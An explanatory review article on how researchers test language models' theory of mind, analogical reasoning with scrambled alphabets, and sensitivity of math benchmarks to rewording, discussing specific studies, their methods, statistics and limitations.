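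A habit of helpfulness alone probably doesn't explain this. To test whether the models could choose the right action at all, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The seven models' average rose from 64.3% to 97.4% on true or false belief, and from 53.2% to 91.9% on self knowledge. A habit of telling people things should have kept scores low with the list too. The models can therefore answer questions about a character's belief and act on a belief stated in the prompt, but they often can't work out a belief and act on it without writing anything down. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement with the list, so they also had trouble choosing the action.

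The scoring raises a separate problem for the self-knowledge condition. Asking B loses half a point but leads to a right answer, for a total of 0.5. Passing earns one point if the contents haven't changed, so its average score is *p*, the probability that they haven't. Asking is therefore the better choice only when *p* is below 0.5. A model that sees an apple go into a box, leaves the room and hears of no further changes might reasonably think the apple is probably still there. If it passed for that reason, the game would count this as a failure of self-knowledge.

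Ackerman also asked a simpler question that doesn't depend on the payoffs: "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" Six models averaged 61.5%, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored 52.5%. So the weakness seems real, though it might come from reading the scenario as a story. Readers normally assume that a story's narrator will mention anything important, but under this game's rules, the model isn't told about moves it can't see.

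### Do models track beliefs or just events?

Ackerman also made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set had more events but no more changes in what anyone knew or believed. Another had more of these changes, with the total number of events kept the same. For example, someone might move an object, making an absent teammate's belief false, and then move it back, making the belief true again.

For models without a reasoning trace, extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered scores on the conditions about other players, while extra events had small and inconsistent effects. This fits the idea that the models keep an internal record of who believes what and have trouble updating it many times. A shortcut based on a few words in the story would not obviously produce the same pattern.

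The result is less specific to belief tracking than it sounds. Someone's belief changes only when an event relevant to the question occurs, such as the object being moved or the relevant player leaving, and a model can ignore most other events. A model that kept a record of objects and exits, then used a rule to work out the answer at the end, would also do worse as the relevant events multiplied. Models with a reasoning trace were sensitive to extra events as well, because the additional text gave them more chances to make mistakes.

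In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used repeated games. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee does best by predicting what the employer will do. An algorithm played the employer and adapted to the employee's expected choices. GPT-5's average payoff as the employee did not differ significantly from that of 67 people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

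Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to the sequence of choices. Some models learned only from past rewards, some included beliefs about the opponent, and some included beliefs about how the opponent would react to the player's own moves. The last kind best described people's choices in the employee game. This is better evidence of how people reach their choices than a score is, but a formula that includes beliefs can predict a player's choices even if the player reaches them another way. In addition, the opponent was an algorithm with no beliefs, so a player could beat it by learning its patterns.

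### Inside the model

Evidence about what causes a model's answers has to come from its internal workings. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked for the components that produce answers to false-belief stories. They considered three explanations: the model has memorised the pattern of such stories, it has a specialised process for beliefs, or it uses a general process for tracking things that change.

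They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Each of its 48 layers contains 40 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, which makes 1,920 heads in total. The researchers wrote prompts in three domains, each with a version in which something goes out of date and one in which it doesn't:

| Domain | Out of date | Up to date |
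|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck and drives off before Bob moves it | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs the truck after Bob moves it |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

In the code, `a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps the old values. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` also shows the new value. The photograph stories follow Zaitchik's version of the Sally-Anne task.

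The main experiment went like this:

1. The researchers paired an out-of-date prompt with an up-to-date one that had the same right answer. For example, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing it, or from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. Alice would look on Elm Avenue in both.
2. They ran the model on the second story and saved the output of a single head at the last token of the prompt.
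3. They ran the model on the first story, but replaced that head's output with the saved one.
4. They measured how far this moved the model's preference from Elm Avenue towards Juniper Lane, and then repeated the process for every head and for many pairs of prompts.

The pairing is the clever part. Both stories have the answer "Elm Avenue", so swapping in a head that carries only the answer should have no effect. A head that carries the information "Alice's belief is up to date" should make the model treat the first story as if she had seen the move, and push its answer towards Juniper Lane. The score for a head *h* is

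s(h) = log odds after the swap − log odds before the swap

where the log odds compare Juniper Lane with Elm Avenue. Other pairs changed the answer and kept Alice's belief out of date or up to date in both stories, and a third kind changed both.

The heads that responded to whether a belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The sum of the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores from pairs in which both the belief's accuracy and the answer changed. The model therefore seems to work in two stages, first registering whether the belief matches the world and then retrieving the old or the new location.

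Sahin and colleagues then compared the scores of the 1,920 heads across domains. The scores correlated 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. If the first stage were specific to beliefs, the heads that mattered for beliefs should have mattered much less for photographs and code. Most heads had no detectable effect in any one domain, so a fairly small number with large effects drive these correlations. But those are the heads that matter for the answer, and it is hard to see why the same heads would matter in a Python task if the model had only memorised the plot of false-belief stories.

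### Borrowing a signal from a photograph

Two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes, so the researchers also tested whether a signal from one task would work in another. They took 22 heads that were important for beliefs and calculated, separately for each domain, the average difference between the heads' outputs on out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then added this difference to the heads' outputs while the model worked on other prompts.

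On belief stories, the signal from belief prompts shifted the log odds towards the other location by 20.9. The signal from photographs shifted them by 23.2 and the signal from code by 15.6, both compared with random changes of the same size. The code signal, a difference calculated entirely from Python programs, therefore had about 75% of the belief signal's effect. Transfer in other directions was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph prompts, and only 36% of the code signal's effect on code prompts. The domains share part of the mechanism, but the code results show that the rest may differ considerably.

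In a second kind of intervention, which had more modest results, the researchers added or removed a single signal just before the layers that retrieve the answer. Removing it from false-belief stories made the later heads attend more to the new location than the old one, as they had predicted, but the model's accuracy on those stories barely fell, from 96.9% to 94.2%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%. The signal influences where the model attends, but other routes evidently contribute to its answer.

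In all the belief and photograph stories, the out-of-date answer was also the first location mentioned, so a head that seemed to track outdated beliefs might only have been tracking position. To separate the two, the researchers matched the position of the right answer across paired programs in the code prompts. Swapping heads still had about 90% or more of its usual effect in most comparisons. Position therefore can't fully explain the code results, and is less likely to fully explain the story results.

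They repeated the swaps for beliefs and photographs in a second open-weight model, Gemma-2-27B-it, and again found overlapping heads for the two domains and a later group for retrieving the answer. They measured the overlap between belief and code, and the effects of borrowed signals, only in Qwen. Both models date from 2024, well before the models that Ackerman found to be nearly perfect with a reasoning trace. The prompts came from three story templates and one code template.

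### What a shared mechanism leaves open

These results are evidence against a specialised process for detecting false beliefs, at least in this model and for simple stories. They don't show that the model fails to represent beliefs. It may use a general mechanism to keep track of what Alice thinks, just as a person counts coins with the same arithmetic they use to count apples.

The experiment also covers only the end of the process. The researchers swapped outputs at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model may already have inferred that Alice missed the move. That inference requires connecting driving away with not seeing, and not seeing with keeping an old belief. For a photograph, the model has to compare the times of two events, and for a Python list it has to account for what `copy()` does. It might handle each of these differently and then record the result in the same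 way. If so, the part that best deserves the name "theory of mind" would come before the part the researchers tested. They acknowledge that other components may be specific to beliefs, and cite Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2026), who found a signal in a language model that depends on whether one character can observe another's actions.

Hu and colleagues' second question is whether models compute their answers as people do, and the evidence leans towards no. Brain-imaging studies have found that the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The standard interpretation is that people have brain mechanisms dedicated to thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues did not find an equivalent in Qwen. Some neuroscientists dispute the standard interpretation, and if they are right, people and models may be less different than they seem.

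If a model uses the same attention heads for belief stories and matched photograph stories, researchers can't measure its capacity to reason about beliefs by subtracting one score from the other. For a model that gets 95% of each right, the difference would be zero, but the subtraction would have removed a process the model uses for beliefs. The photograph task can still help to explain a failure, but it can't show that a success on belief stories came from something other than representing beliefs.

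A general mechanism would be most likely to fail when two people believe different things. Each question in the experiment concerned one person's belief and had two possible answers, so the model only had to distinguish "old" from "new". In a harder story, Alice could leave after seeing the truck on Elm Avenue, Carol could leave after it moves to Juniper Lane, and Bob could then drive it somewhere else. Alice would still believe the truck was on Elm Avenue, while Carol would believe it was on Juniper Lane. If changing a few attention heads altered the answer about Alice but not the one about Carol, that would be good evidence that the model represents each person's belief separately.

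## Do unfamiliar alphabets test analogical reasoning?

Analogical reasoning means finding a relation in one case and applying it to another. Three psychologists had argued that GPT-3 could do this, but their critics suspected that it could handle only problems that resembled its training text. To test this, the critics changed the order of the alphabet, much as Ullman had changed what the characters in a story could see.

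The problems were letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. The solver sees one string of letters change into another and has to change a third string in the same way. In the scrambled version, the prompt first gives an alphabet with its 26 letters in a new order. The scrambled alphabet in the table begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a.

| Alphabet | Example | Problem | Expected answer |
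|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Scrambled, one step | x y l k → x y l w | t n j r → ? | t n j q |
| Scrambled, two steps | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r → ? | t n j a |

In the ordinary problem, *d* becomes the next letter, *e*, so *l* becomes *m*. The one-step scrambled problem uses the letters at the same positions in a made-up alphabet. There *k* becomes the next letter, *w*, so *r* becomes *q*. In the two-step problem, *k* becomes *b*, skipping *w*, so *r* becomes *a*.

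### What a drop in accuracy implies

An analogy problem in a scrambled alphabet is a counterfactual task, a familiar task with one convention changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output under conditions *w*. For addition, *w* includes the number base. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same, except that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well in both bases. If a model does much worse in base 9, it probably relies partly on something specific to base 10, such as memorised sums.

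This inference assumes that the model understood the changed convention and that the changed task is no harder in itself. Wu and colleagues checked the first assumption with simpler questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it is 20). They admit that the second is difficult to guarantee. For example, they asked models for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. But they add that needing this extra step may itself be a sign of depending on the familiar version.

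Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, including programming, chess and logic. The models usually scored above chance on the changed versions, but well below their scores on the familiar ones. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does, because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while base 11 is much closer to ordinary arithmetic than base 16 is. Problems that were harder in the familiar version were usually harder in the changed one too, which suggests that the models used some of the same reasoning for both, so Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the models were only reciting.

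### GPT-3 and the scrambled alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) made the original claim that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to solve analogies without direct training on them. They gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string problems with six kinds of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, and sorting. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', and the problem types that were harder for the students tended to be harder for GPT-3 too.

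In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) objected that letter-string problems appear on public web pages, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged during peer review. They wrote new problems using the scrambled alphabet above and two-step intervals. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It stayed about the same only on the other two, removing repeated letters and sorting, where the problem already contains every letter of the answer. The accuracy of 121 students stayed close to its level on the original problems.

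Hodel and West changed both the alphabet and the interval. When they changed only the interval and kept the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3's accuracy also fell on most kinds of problem, so the unfamiliar alphabet did not cause the whole drop seen when both were changed.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of symbols. On the simplest problems, which used only one-step intervals, people solved 75.4% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the alphabets became stranger, while the models' accuracy fell, most sharply with symbols. The human advantage was smaller on harder problems. When the solver also had to generalise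 the rule, for example from single letters to pairs of letters, people solved 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

### Letting the model count with code

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that the scrambled problems contain a hidden task demand. In their view, solving them requires converting letters into positions by counting along a list, and language models are known to count badly.

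To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The prompt did not tell it to use code, but it usually wrote a short program to look up the letters' positions. The one-step problem in the table would become 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 5, followed by 9 10 11 12 → ?. The answer is 9 10 11 13, and the thirteenth letter of the unfamiliar alphabet is *q*.

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code, but when it could run code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's (*p* = 0.92). The code-running version solved only 22.5% when told not to use code, so the code made the difference. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 a little, but it still scored well below both people and the version with code.

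"Not significantly different" is a fairly loose match. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same reply breaks down the results for 120 problems, which the researchers marked by hand. GPT-4 with code solved 40 of the 60 one-step problems and 30 of the 60 two-step ones. With only 60 problems, the 95% confidence interval around the two-step score of 50% runs from about 37% to 63%.

Accuracy also varied widely by kind of problem, which the totals don't show. On one-step problems, GPT-4 with code got 37 of 40 right on the first four kinds of change, but only 3 of 20 on repairing and sorting. Many of its wrong answers followed a reasonable rule that wasn't the expected one. For example, x k l y w might become x y l k w through sorting or through swapping the second and fourth letters. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but only the sorted answer counts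 as correct. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 fitted an alternative rule of this kind. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors.

### Is converting letters to numbers a fair solution?

Lewis and Mitchell dispute that the problems require knowing letters' positions. A solver doesn't need to know that *r* is the twelfth letter in the unfamiliar alphabet to see that *q* comes next. They also point out that Hofstadter designed his letter-string problems to avoid arithmetic so that they would test general mechanisms of analogy.

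Another objection is that the code turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, which the scrambled alphabet was supposed to prevent. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 produced this restatement by itself. The conversion is therefore arguably analogical reasoning.

Their reply is convincing as evidence that GPT-4 with a code interpreter can solve unfamiliar analogies, but less convincing about GPT-4 alone, which solved about a fifth of them. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-4 can use the idea of "the next letter" directly in a new alphabet, because the program did that step with numbers.

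### Does naming the next letter rule out counting?

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the made-up alphabets by asking for the letter just after or just before a given one. On questions affected by the scrambling, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. With symbols in place of letters, it got both right every time.

These checks don't rule out the counting explanation for Hodel and West's two-step problems. A model can name the letter after *k* by finding *k* in the prompt and copying the next letter, but to name the letter two places after *k*, it has to do this twice or count. Stevenson and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested both tasks directly, and all four of their models did worse at two places than at one.

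The checks are much better evidence about Lewis and Mitchell's own simplest problems, which needed only one step. In the symbol alphabets, that step was replacing a symbol with its neighbour. GPT-4 could name the neighbours perfectly, yet the models' accuracy fell most on these alphabets. There were only 40 such problems, but it is hard to see how counting could explain the result.

Stevenson and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 3.5. It named neighbouring letters about equally well in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols, but its accuracy on analogies fell from 68% in Latin to 46% with symbols. Children scored 62% in Latin and 67% with symbols.

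A one-step analogy requires more than naming a neighbouring letter. The solver must first recognise from the example that *w* comes just after *k*, then find the letter just after *r*. Lewis and Mitchell's checks tested the second step. Webb and colleagues tested something closer to the first by asking GPT-4 for the interval between two letters of the scrambled alphabet. For intervals between −2 and 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

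Webb and colleagues treat this as a failure to count. But recognising how two things are related is a central part of analogical reasoning, so a model that can't do it may lack part of the target capacity. The same doubt applies to their two-step problems about adding a letter, where GPT-4 with code got 9 of 10 wrong. It had assumed that the interval in the example was one step, without using code to check. Asking "Does *w* come just after *k*?" would help separate a failure to count from a failure to recognise the relation, because a model could answer without giving a number.

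### Newer models

All of these results come from old models. Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer ones on the scrambled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used, in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026). Each model configuration answered 1,200 problems, 100 for each kind of change at each interval.

| Model | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
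| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

GPT-5.4's scores refute the idea that language models in general can't solve analogies in a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell did not claim this. They tested GPT models with simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work, and the published version of their paper has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*. Stevenson and colleagues made a broader claim, agreeing with an earlier suggestion that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human. That claim is now hard to defend, although Long and colleagues did not test symbol alphabets, on which the older models had done worst.

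The new scores don't settle the argument about counting, because Long and colleagues don't say whether the models could run code. If GPT-5.4 could, its result improves on the one Webb and colleagues got from GPT-4 in the same way. If it couldn't, it must have kept track of the positions or the order by some other means, and counting and analogy are no longer obstacles for it on these problems.

GLM-5.3's two-step score is below the 51.5% that people scored in the study by Webb and colleagues, while the other four models' scores are above it. The 51.5% is not a good estimate of what people can do. It comes from 97 people recruited online, who each answered six problems after seeing an example in the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West's students, who did well on two-step problems, had also seen an example in the scrambled alphabet.

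The marking may also explain some of the models' low scores. On two-step problems that required repairing a sequence, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3%, GLM-5.3 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. GPT-4 with code had got all ten of its repair problems wrong, but each answer fitted an alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer and did not classify the errors, so the newer models' wrong answers may also have fitted alternative rules. Excluding the repair problems would raise Qwen's two-step score from 63% to about 75%, but GLM's only to 34%, so GLM's difficulty is more general.

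Long and colleagues did not include the ordinary alphabet either. Wu's inference depends on a drop in performance from the familiar version to the changed one, which a single score can't show. GLM-5.3 might do much better with the ordinary alphabet, which would suggest it relies on familiar material, or it might do equally badly because it has trouble with letter strings of any kind.

### When the unfamiliar alphabet becomes familiar

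Hodel and West made their alphabet, problems and code public, which meant that later models could train on them. The GPT-4 version that Webb and colleagues tested had training data up to December 2023, a few months after Hodel and West's paper first appeared. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new alphabet, beginning n h v b o, and GPT-4 with code did about as well (*p* = 0.52).

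Long and colleagues used only the published alphabet. By November 2026, that alphabet had been public for about three years, and the preprint by Webb and colleagues, which includes a worked solution, had been public for more than two. A model might have memorised some of the answers. It might also have seen the sequence x y l k w b f often enough to continue it as easily as a b c d. The task would then no longer be counterfactual for that model, even with new problems.

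Memory alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's results. Its accuracy on one-step problems rose from 89.33% at low reasoning effort to 99.17% at high effort, and more reasoning should make little difference if a model is only recalling answers. But knowing the alphabet could still have made the reasoning easier.

Researchers could easily have prevented models from memorising particular alphabets by generating a new one for every problem, since there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters. A model trained on thousands of scrambled-alphabet problems might still do well on any new alphabet. It would then have the general procedure that Wu and colleagues were looking for, but its success would be weaker evidence that it could find analogies between, say, two stories.

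Even with a new alphabet, a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it. The model could have converted the letters to numbers, or found each neighbour in the list by copying. Evidence about its attention heads could distinguish such methods. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning in large language models* (2025) identified heads that convert tokens into abstract variables based on how the tokens are related, others that continue the pattern in those variables, and a third group that converts the result back into a token. If a model used the same heads for ordinary and scrambled alphabets, and disabling them caused similar errors in both, that would be good evidence that it was applying one general method.

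## What does it show when a reworded question gets a different answer?

The scrambled alphabets changed a convention on purpose, so that an answer memorised for the ordinary alphabet would be wrong. Other probes reword a question in ways that shouldn't matter, for example by changing a name or the layout. A different answer could mean that the model was matching patterns in the text instead of reasoning, but it could also be due to chance or to the new version being harder.

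### Three causes of a changed answer

In a typical grade-school word problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35 in total. How many are left? A model might correctly answer 39 but give a wrong answer when Leah is renamed Fatima.

The change might be random, since sampling can produce 39 on one run and 41 on the next. A researcher can check this by running both versions many times. Chance easily explains the difference if the model gets Leah's problem right in 17 of 20 runs and Fatima's in 15, but not if the counts are 20 and 3.

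A repeatable difference might arise because one version of the question is harder. In a word problem about Leah's chocolates, changing her name doesn't affect the arithmetic, but giving her 3,287 chocolates makes it harder. If the difference disappears when the model can use a calculator, arithmetic was probably the cause.

If neither chance nor difficulty explains the gap, the model probably depends on the wording. Testing this requires many reworded problems, because any single one may have an oddity that the researcher missed, and a scoring method that accepts correct answers however they are phrased.

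### When the layout changes the score

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capital letters in a label or the punctuation after it. They tried 10 layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout about 14% of the time.

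The scoring method may explain much of these gaps. Sampling can't explain them, because the researchers mostly checked which valid answer had the highest probability, and neither can reading difficulty, because a colon is no harder to read than a dash. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared the probabilities of the options. When the model wrote out its answer and a second model judged it, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

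A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers given under each of the 12 templates to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, they were mixed on 48%.

The models always took the most likely next token, so random sampling didn't cause the changes in answers either. But a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49 will pick the right one every time until a trivial change to the prompt makes the wrong one more likely. Such near-ties should be common on questions where the model is almost guessing, which may be why GPQA Diamond had the most changes.

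### A hundred problems in fifty versions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 ways to make 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

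They also stressed how much scores varied between sets. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points, which isn't unusually large for sets of only 100 problems. If a model had an independent 79% chance of solving each problem, which is about Gemma's average, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would typically beat the worst by about 18. The gap does show that names and numbers affect which problems the model solves.

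Changing only the names in a problem is the cleanest test of wording. Scores on the original problems were close to the middle of the range for renamed versions. Most of the drop in scores came from changing the numbers, which also changes the arithmetic.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the call to $24, and another takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell by more with each added clause, which they considered a sign of pattern-matching. But longer problems are harder for people too, and the researchers acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add one step.

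Their best evidence came from adding clauses that shouldn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Giving models eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause usually didn't help much, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

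Larger numbers can't explain the kiwi error, because the model did the sums correctly but then subtracted a number it shouldn't have. It may have treated the clause as a hint, since nearly every number in a school problem matters. Readers of the altered false-belief stories seem to have made a similar assumption about details. Without results from people on the same problems, we don't know how many children would also subtract the five kiwis.

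### Larger numbers in the new versions

Długosz and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 20 of the 25 models, using a mixed-effects analysis so that 50 versions of one problem would not count as 50 independent tests. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new versions, and scores fell by 5.3 points on average. Eight models had statistically significant drops when tested individually. After correction for testing 20 models, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

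This weakens the original claim, but it doesn't show that the other 19 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a real drop of three or four points, and no drop smaller than 6.8 points reached significance. Nearly all the models got worse, which also suggests a real effect, but they all answered the same 100 originals, so they would all score lower on the new versions if the originals happened to be slightly easier.

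In one respect, the originals were easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues said they had kept the numbers in similar ranges, but Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained significantly larger ones. To measure how much this mattered, they gave each problem a number load:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The measure is the sum of log₁₀ *n* over every whole number *n* written in digits in the problem. For the chocolates, it is log₁₀ 32 + log₁₀ 42 + log₁₀ 35 ≈ 4.67. If each number were ten times as large, the sum would be 7.67, because each number would gain a digit. When the researchers added this measure to the regression, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

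Clearer evidence about phi-2 came from asking it to write a short Python program for each problem, so that the computer did the arithmetic. With the simpler of two such prompts, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the new versions. Its earlier 20-point drop disappeared, which suggests the model could work out which calculation was needed but often made mistakes in doing it.

For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, number size had no significant effect with the original prompt, but the drop in accuracy stopped being significant with each of four alternative prompts. Długosz and colleagues suspect that these two models were repeating patterns from their training data, but concede that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same results. The drop also stopped being significant for Llama 3 8B, but that model clearly had a different problem. Two of the new prompts cut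 its accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 21% and 16%, partly because it often gave no answer.

The number load is a rough control for arithmetic difficulty because it ignores fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, so some of the remaining drop could still be due to arithmetic. The re-analysis also covered only open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. It left out the longer problems and the irrelevant clauses, so it doesn't challenge the kiwi result, which was the strongest evidence in the original study.

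Some of the new versions were also faulty. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, point to one in which Andre catches six cod, but the problem gives the weights of only the first, second and last. The template seems to have changed the number of fish but not the list of weights. A template that no model could solve would lower scores by one point, nearly a fifth of the average drop of 5.3 points.

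### New stories with the same numbers

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of larger numbers by keeping the numbers and the answer fixed while language models rewrote the story. For example, 100 cookies shared among six nephews might become 100 cupcakes shared among six cousins. People checked every new problem. The researchers tested 14 models, counting GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 twice because they ran each at two reasoning settings. In their main analysis, all 14 did significantly worse on the new stories, by 4.0 points on average.

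That analysis used a filter that favoured harder problems. Three other models first tried every new problem, and the filter kept a problem if their results differed. If all three were right or all three were wrong, it kept the problem only if its wording was moderately similar to the original. The strictest version removed all such problems regardless of wording.

| Filter | New problems kept | Average drop | Models with a significant drop |
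|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points | 11 of 14 |
| Main analysis | 300 | 4.0 points | 14 of 14 |
| Strictest | 111 | 12.0 points | 14 of 14 |

The drop grew because the filter removed problems that models tended to find easy. The filter would have produced a drop even if the new stories had been exactly as hard as the old ones on average, since the researchers compared the selected problems with all 100 originals. The unfiltered comparison is fairer, but even there, plain paraphrases of the originals lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, so the new stories lowered it only about one point more than ordinary rewording did. The counts of models with significant drops also don't correct for testing 14 models. With the correction that Długosz and colleagues used, the count would fall to six models in the main analysis and three without the filter.

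Singh and colleagues read through the failures and found that some of the new stories were clearly harder. In one, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11 of it on four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. Models often did worse on another new story based on the same original, in which Priya buys fruit and vegetable baskets at the same prices. The wording is that she "spent $1100" and was left with 1% of her money. Read literally, this makes the answer 1,099 vegetable baskets, although both stories were supposed to have the answer 1,088. A model marked wrong for answering 1,099 may have understood the story perfectly well.

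GSM-SEM is therefore good evidence that new stories lower scores a little, even for fairly recent models, but weak evidence that the models depend on familiar wording. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, sorted by the type and severity of the change. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and layout changes well. All four did badly when the prompt ended with conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard the task. That is a weakness, but a model that follows the wrong instruction may still be able to do the arithmetic.

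### Building Humanity's First Exam

These studies mostly compared averages, which don't show whether a model fails the same problems every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this directly by running each prompt six times, on families of four similar prompts. The tasks are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, built the test in five steps:

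1. They wrote 321 seed prompts that people could solve without special knowledge. At least one of five models had to fail each seed at least once in four runs.
2. They wrote four variants of each seed, for example by renaming things or rearranging a picture. The variants had to test the same skill at the same difficulty, although the answer could change. At least one of seven models also had to fail each variant. They couldn't find enough such variants for six seeds, which left 315 families.
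3. Four people tried each seed, and the researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three people solved.
4. They checked for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task, and removed another 115 families.
5. They dropped one variant from each family. This was a flagged variant if there was one, and otherwise the one that models found easiest.

This left 136 families with 544 prompts, 316 of which included an image. The researchers tested 18 models without tools such as web search or code.

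### Scoring one success and sixteen

Suppose a model gets a prompt right in *c* of *n* = 6 runs. Its single-try score is *c*/*n*. The other two scores imagine drawing four of the six runs at random. If C(*a*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *a*, then

P(at least one of four is right) = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)

P(all four are right) = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

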